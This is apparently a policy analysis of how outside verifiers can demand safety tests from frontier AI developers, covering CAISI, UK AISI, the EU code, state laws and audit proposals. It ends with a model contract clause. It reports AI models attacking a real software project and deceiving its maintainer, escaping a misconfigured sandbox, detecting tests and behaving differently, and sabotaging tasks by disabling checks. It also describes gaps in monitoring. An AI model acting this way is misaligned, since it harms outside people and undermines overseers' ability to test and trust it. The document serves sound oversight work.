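The FDA's requirements and the EPA's orders are the easiest to compare, because both oblige a company to produce new evidence about a product that is on the market or about to enter it. The FDA issues roughly a hundred times as many requirements a year as the EPA issues orders. One EPA order can contain several tests, and many of the FDA's requirements are routine children's studies, but these differences probably explain only part of the gap. The FDA usually imposes its requirements at approval, when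 its staff have just reviewed all the evidence and the company is waiting for a decision, whereas the EPA has to build a separate case for each order.

The 52% figure is the share of the FDA's rejection letters that ask for another trial, not the share of all drug applicants. If the FDA turns down about half of first submissions, the share of applicants asked for another trial would be nearer a quarter, though the two figures come from different samples. The NRC's total includes many questions that needed no new analysis, so it can't sensibly be compared with either agency's orders.

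The AI Office would learn more from comparing developers' evaluation plans from before and after August 2026 than from a count of zero orders after four months, especially if companies that had never tested for sabotage on long tasks had since begun to do so.

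## What outside testers of AI can demand today

The European Commission can insist on testing a model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. Other outside testers mostly have to persuade the developer to give them access. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test models because companies agree to it, and private evaluators test whatever their contracts cover. Three American states now regulate developers' safety plans, but they let developers choose most of the tests.

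### Government testers in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no power to license AI models. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs federal agencies to design a framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National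 Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The order does not name CAISI, and it states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The framework would do little about the missing sabotage test in the earlier example. The company has already tested its model for hacking, so the government might spend 30 days checking those results without testing for sabotage.

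Outsiders would also struggle to judge how good the government's tests were. The benchmarks are classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but not published it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. That could improve the tests, but developers could still decline to take part.

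The White House has had more influence over developers than the order suggests. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, the administration tried to keep out a foreign government's testers.

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and it usually tests leading models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but notes that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

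On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. Kelly adds that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

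The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. By then the three September models had been on sale for almost three weeks, so AISI could no longer test them before release.

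British politicians disagree about whether to give AISI legal powers. *Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of a legal power to access models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They list the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment as a separate gap. Without that power, AISI could find sabotage in a model and be unable to stop the company from releasing it.

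The British government has so far declined to legislate. In July a minister told Parliament that a law could eventually form part of its approach (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). In early December the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. A day later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). The government instead wants an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

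### Evaluators under the EU code

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. The code's safety chapter has two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is, for the risk in question, about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through a full risk assessment. It can also do so if it starts looking for evaluators early and still cannot find anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

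Under the first exception, companies don't have to pay for a new outside evaluation of every small update. But the developer compares the models itself, and two models can look equally safe because nobody has tested either for sabotage.

How often companies can use the second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their skills and on their financial, managerial and operational independence from the developer. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A published score would make it harder for a company to claim that it could find no qualified evaluator. But if the AI Office required a very high score, few evaluators would qualify and the claim would more often be true.

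The code gives evaluators few rights. The developer hires them and agrees with them on what to test. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control over a model, so an evaluator could reasonably suggest testing for sabotage on long tasks. If the developer only wanted to test whether the model could copy itself to another computer, the evaluator could not force it to do more. The AI Office could challenge that choice if it knew about it.

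Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators have more freedom to test for things the developer left out. The developer still decides which applicants to accept, and the same exception applies for similarly safe models.

### Evaluators under contract

Outside the code, a private evaluator can demand only what its contract with the developer provides. The contract might cover one model, three weeks and two kinds of risk. An evaluator that notices a worrying pattern on the last day has to ask for more time, and the developer may be about to launch the model.

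Some evaluators want a broader arrangement called embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company for an extended period with much the same access as employees. They could see models that the company uses only internally and talk to the staff who decided against a test. If nobody had checked for sabotage, an embedded evaluator would have a good chance of finding out, even if the documents the company chose to send did not mention it.

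But noticing the gap does not give the evaluator a right to fill it. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Its questions include how evaluators could expand the scope of their work partway through, how to resolve disputes about this, and when a developer may redact or delay the results. That the AI Office is asking suggests the field has no standard answers.

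### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety plan. From 2028, Illinois will also require these developers to have an outsider check that they followed their plans. None of the three laws expressly allows an agency or auditor to order tests beyond those in the plan.

California's SB 53 came first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. A company must run the tests its published framework promises, such as those for biological weapons and hacking, but the state has nothing to verify about sabotage on long tasks if the company makes no claim about it.

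New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows nearly the same model. Illinois also copied much of it, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The state's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The Illinois framework must cover topics including the assessment of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, evaluations by third parties and risks from the company's internal use of its models (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)). A company could not leave internal use out of its framework, but it might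 satisfy the law by describing how staff monitor the model, without ever running an experiment to see whether the monitoring catches sabotage.

From 1 January 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether each large developer has complied with Illinois's frontier AI law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in the United States. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

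Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as part of a wider shift from disclosure to independent verification. The audits should make it riskier for a company to publish a plan and then ignore it, but auditing a company against its own plan can reward it for promising little. Suppose one developer promises to run 200 sabotage tasks and runs 150, while another promises none and runs none. The first could face a penalty for breaking its plan, but the second can get a clean report even though it knows much less about its model.

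Auditors may still have some influence over the plan, though the law does not require developers to take their advice. An auditor who has read several companies' frameworks will notice which of them leaves out sabotage and can mention it. The developer may prefer to add the test rather than explain the omission every year.

Some bills would have states license private verifiers. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm those models caused. A verifier under such a law could refuse a certificate until the developer had tested for sabotage, much as the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. The developer could still sell its model without the certificate, so the verifier's influence would depend on how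 much the developer feared lawsuits. Verifiers might also compete for customers by asking for fewer tests, unless the state was willing to take away their licences.

### What outside testers have found

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with a live internet connection and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

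AISI then designed a follow-up, published in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attacks were no less frequent, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

AISI set out to test how well the model could hack, but its most worrying result concerned whether the model would knowingly attack a stranger. An evaluator whose contract covered only the first question might have recorded a high hacking score and stopped there. AISI could pursue the second question because it had enough access to rerun the scenario and was free to change its research plan.

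The result is limited evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because customers get the version with safeguards. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often generated statements that they were being tested. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when a situation looks like a test.

Another outside test went wrong because of the tester's setup. eWeek reports that the security firm Irregular was testing a Meta model when a misconfiguration let the model reach the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Meta disclosed the incident on 6 August. The incident too revealed behaviour that nobody was testing for, but it gives developers a fair reason to ask how outside testers will contain a model before they give those testers access.

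### Is voluntary access enough?

Voluntary testing can begin quickly. AISI published a follow-up about three months after an unexpected result. It needed neither a new law from Parliament nor a statement of need that a court might reject two years later.

Testers can also learn more through voluntary cooperation than through a legal order. AISI tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, while the EU's implementing regulation does not mention such versions. A developer that trusts its testers may explain how a model works, suggest where to look and quickly fix a broken test environment, whereas one that expects a fine is more likely to have its lawyers check every answer.

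Reynolds objects to a British law because the leading developers are in the United States and China and might keep their models out of Britain rather than submit to its rules. British organisations would then lack tools to defend themselves against other people's AI. This objection is stronger against making companies wait for approval than against a power to ask for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept selling models in the EU since the Commission gained that power, although the EU is a larger market than Britain and the Commission has not yet announced any use of the power.

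However, a company can end or narrow voluntary access when it suits them, or when its government asks. AISI did not have to do anything wrong for the September episode to happen. A tester that depends on being invited back also has a reason to avoid awkward questions, even if no one tells it to. And the companies that volunteer are probably not the ones that most need outside testing. A developer that has skipped its sabotage tests to meet a launch date has little reason to invite AISI to run them.

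A legal power need not end cooperation. After the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office relied on voluntary answers before it made formal demands. In Britain, AISI could likewise rely on its agreements and use a legal power only when a company refused.

Such a power would help less if the refusal came from the US government. In September, a British law might have left OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between a British government order and a White House request. They could have avoided the conflict by delaying the release of their new models in Britain, which is close to the outcome Reynolds fears.

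## What a verifier would need in order to demand a further test

AISI and private evaluators can suggest a test, but the developer usually decides whether anyone runs it. A verifier needs written terms that let it insist on a test, set out in a law or its contract before it starts work. Recent proposals for auditing AI developers cover some of these terms.

### Recent proposals for auditing AI developers

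In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for independent safety audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a whole company instead of one model.

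One reason is what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, so an audit can approve the best-behaved version and miss a riskier one. In the running example, a verifier that checks only the public model might never see the version that the company's engineers leave working overnight with wider permissions. A product can also become riskier while the model stays the same, for example if the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them are no longer true.

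They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column of the table applies the levels to the missing sabotage test. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Estimated cost | How the gap might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, plus some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | The auditor asks, and relies heavily on the company's answer |
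| AAL-2 | Months of deeper access, with internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | The auditor finds the decision not to test in the records it samples |
| AAL-3 | Years of full access, with authority to examine anything of concern | Several million dollars a year | The auditor sees major decisions as the company makes them |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | The auditor could detect even deliberate concealment |

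Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They want auditors to be able to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected, but full authority to examine any area of concern appears only at AAL-3. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 who noticed that nobody had tested for sabotage could still need the company's agreement to do much about it.

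Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) go further on access in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Under their plan for embedded evaluation, the company would have to give evaluators any information they asked for unless it gave them a specific reason for refusing. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings.

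Two early trials show how much the terms of access matter. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, including that the system did not monitor agents launched by other agents. The review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was much more restricted. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

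### Eight terms

A verifier first needs to see the whole evaluation plan, including tests that the company abandoned, considered but rejected, or ran without reporting. Otherwise it can't tell whether a missing test was never run or was run and had a bad result. Even an honest company can overlook part of its own record. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth in August, after assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a set that its first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

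The second term is a written list of triggers. Without one, a developer could dispute the verifier's authority each time it demanded a test. The triggers should describe gaps in the evidence without requiring proof of danger. Otherwise the verifier would have the same problem as the EPA before 2016, which often needed evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide it. The list might let a verifier demand a test when no adequate test covers a serious risk, when an existing test turns out to be unreliable, or when an incident casts doubt on an earlier result.

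The verifier also has to be able to specify the test and its pass mark, because a company can satisfy a vague demand with easy tasks. If a model sabotages none of 200 long software tasks, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true sabotage rate is below about 1.5%, since a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing all 200 without sabotage (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without sabotage. The company and the verifier may disagree about which rate is low enough, and they should settle this before either sees a result. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measurements and success criteria in advance for the same reason.

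How much access the verifier needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive for detecting a developer that had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, the important step was from no access to the inner layers to some access.

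A company that refuses to share its weights could therefore sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had built, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier model. For a sabotage test, the verifier would need at least the version of the model the company plans to release, with the same tools and permissions, and the text of the model's reasoning. The European Commission's rule that access may extend to everything employees can reach would be a sensible upper limit.

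A verifier needs time and computing power before release as well as access, because a company can grant excellent access only a few days before launch. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wide internal use of its Mythos Preview model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use, and that long tasks were hard to test properly in a short time. Even with enough computing power to run many tasks at once, a verifier needs time to design them and read the transcripts.

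The verifier would also need a rule on who pays. The developer should pay for the test, since it will earn the money from the release and a verifier on a fixed budget would have to drop tests it considered important. But a verifier that spends only other people's money may ask for too much. A cap on the total cost would help, as would a duty to explain why a cheaper test would not be enough.

Refusing a further test must have consequences for the developer. The mildest is a qualified opinion, in which the verifier accepts the developer's other safety claims but states that it could not assess sabotage. If the gap is too important for that, the verifier can withhold its opinion altogether. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, and cite two financial auditing standards as precedents. These consequences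 work only if customers, insurers or investors care about the opinion. Notifying a regulator is stronger if the regulator can run the test itself, as the AI Office can. A ban on release is the strongest, but a private verifier can impose one only if a law or the developer's own binding promise allows it.

The last term provides for quick review of disputed demands. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid escalation and independent mediation so that disagreements do not hold up an audit. A court case like the Vinyl Institute's would be far too slow. A reviewer who knows the subject could decide within a week whether a demand meets the written terms, while the verifier prepares the test.

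### When the model recognises the test

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) refer to the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by giving the verifier a safer model than it gives customers. An AI model may also behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it.

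Models now very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reported this figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

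Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. The measure draws on the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

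A model that thinks it is being observed may be more careful, or it may be less careful because it treats everyone in the scenario as fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found the second pattern. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. One reason is that some models also state this belief in real use (UK AISI, 2026).

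A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose the model completes all 200 tasks without sabotage, but in 192 of them (96%) it considers that it might be in a test. In the worst case, only the other eight tasks show how it ordinarily behaves. Eight clean tasks rule out only sabotage rates above about 31%, whereas 200 would rule out rates above about 1.5%. The true rate is probably much lower than 31%, because many of the 192 runs may have gone exactly as they would have in real use, but the verifier cannot tell which.

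Another 200 tasks of the same kind would add little. Some other tests would add more:

- **More realistic tasks.** Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, produced test transcripts that models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. A verifier would have to repeat that check for each new model, since newer ones may be better at spotting the difference.
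- **Tasks that start in the middle.** UK AISI has a set of 297 scenarios in which models act as research agents inside an AI company. In its newer "continuation" test, the earlier reasoning and actions already show an intent to sabotage, and the testers see whether the model carries on. The test gives little idea of how often a model would begin sabotage unprompted.
- **Earlier versions of the model.** Charnock and colleagues report that signs of test awareness in OpenAI's o3 rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A version saved before the rise may show behaviour that the final one hides, though it may also have faults that later training fixed.
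- **Replays of known incidents.** Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe problems in an experimental model known as Hacker-Opus. According to Charnock and colleagues, the same model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.
- **Attacks on the safeguards.** Testers can instruct a model to get past the company's monitoring and see whether it succeeds. The result depends on what the model can do, and much less on how it would choose to behave unobserved, though a model could still underperform deliberately.
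- **Records of real work.** The company can search logs of long tasks its staff have already given the model. These were never tests, but nobody planted opportunities for sabotage in them, and subtle damage may be hard to find.

None of these is enough on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. For the sabotage question, it seems best to start with a log search, followed by realistic tasks, and to add continuation tests if the model still seems to recognise that it is being tested.

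### A model clause

The following clause could go into a contract or, with small changes, a law.

Before each release, including wide use inside the company, the verifier would need a complete list of the tests the developer has run, abandoned, rejected or left unreported, with results and reasons. It could demand a further test if no adequate test covers a serious risk named in the developer's safety framework, an applicable code or the verifier's published list; if the model may have recognised a test and the effect on the result is unclear; or if an incident, new research or a change to the model casts doubt on an earlier result. It would not have to show that the model is dangerous. The demand would have to state the trigger, the method, the pass mark, the access required, why existing evidence and cheaper tests are not enough, and how each possible result would affect the verifier's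 opinion. The verifier would make all its demands in one round, unless important new evidence appeared. The developer would have to provide access and computing within ten days, pay for the test up to an agreed cap, and delay the release until the verifier reported or 30 days had passed since the verifier received full access, whichever came first. An independent reviewer would decide any dispute within seven days, while preparation continued. If the developer refused or obstructed a test, the verifier would qualify or withhold its opinion, publish the reason and notify the regulator. The developer could not dismiss the verifier, cut its fee or restrict its access because of a demand.

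In the running example, the company plans to release its model in 30 days. On day 1 it hands over the list, which includes its tests for biological weapons and hacking. The list also includes a rejected test for sabotage on long tasks, with a note that staff considered the risk low. Sabotage is on the verifier's published list of serious risks, so trigger (a) applies.

On day 4 the verifier demands a search of the logs from past overnight tasks, followed by 200 new tasks of at least eight hours each, built from the company's real software projects. The model passes if no sabotage is confirmed. The verifier explains in the demand that one or more failures would lead to a qualified opinion on long, unmonitored work, and that a clean result would count for less if the model often appeared to recognise the test.

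The company objects on day 5 that the log search should be enough. By day 12 the reviewer has rejected the objection, because the logs contain no planted opportunities, so they cannot show what the model would do with one. The company provides access on day 14. With 50 tasks running at once, the model finishes in 32 hours, and the verifier spends the next ten days reading transcripts with help from automated graders.

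Suppose the model sabotaged two of the 200 tasks, each time by disabling a check that would have exposed its own mistake. At that 1% rate, a customer who ran 100 such tasks a month could expect about one sabotaged task a month. The verifier reports on day 27 that it cannot support the company's safety claim for long, unmonitored tasks. Under this clause, the company may still release the model on day 30. It limits tasks to two hours unless a monitor is running, and asks the verifier to test the monitor before it lifts the limit.

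If the company had refused access, the verifier would have withheld its opinion on sabotage and told the regulator. In the EU, the AI Office could then have considered running its own tests on the model. Elsewhere, the company might have lost little except some customers who read the notice.

### Three objections

Developers may worry that the demands will never end, because a verifier can always think of another risk and no set of tests proves a model safe. The clause limits the demands to a single round, with a cap on costs and a delay of at most 30 days after full access. The verifier must also say in advance how each result would affect its opinion, which should rule out tests that could not change it. Henry and Ottaviani found that both sides can do better when the evaluator commits to a standard in advance, which supports this approach.

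The exception for new evidence is the weak point. Researchers often publish new ways for models to fail, and a determined verifier could use each of them to start another round of testing. A narrower exception would prevent that, but it could also stop the verifier from acting on a serious discovery the week before release. The verifier would have to judge which discoveries matter, and developers could not fully predict what it would decide.

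Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. An AAL-1 audit at the middle of the estimated range, $450,000, would take 9% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 million a year, but only 0.009% for one that earns $5 billion. The best answer is to apply the clause only to developers of the most capable models, start with the cheapest useful test, and let companies share test tasks, since most of the work of building a good sabotage test can be done once for all of them. A public fund could cover the remaining cost for small companies.

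Small companies with dangerous models remain a problem. A team of ten can take a powerful model with freely available weights, train it further and give it access to customers' software. Exempting the team because it is poor would not protect those customers. A public fund for testing would protect them better, but taxpayers might subsidise a product that its makers cannot afford to test.

The third objection is that a verifier may lose its client by demanding a test that delays a launch, if the company chooses and pays the verifier. Suppose the verifier earns $1 million a year from the company and expects to keep the contract for five years. If demanding the sabotage test raises the chance of losing the contract by 10 percentage points, the demand costs the verifier about $500,000 in expected fees. Staying quiet may cost it nothing if nobody discovers the flaw. The verifier may also worry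 about losing access, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who probe models risk legal threats.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' payment to be independent of the results, but recognise that an auditor may still hope for future work. They propose waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit, and urgent research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on that company. One option would be for all developers to pay into a common fund, and for a public body to assign each of them a verifier for a fixed term. The law could also require verifiers to demand further tests for the clearest gaps, rather than only allowing them to, so that a verifier could tell an annoyed client that it had no choice.

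These measures would weaken the incentive without removing it, because there are so few frontier developers. In other industries, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A verifier with five equally large AI clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher. Assigning verifiers would stop a company from choosing a lenient one, but the verifier's staff might still hope to work for that company later.
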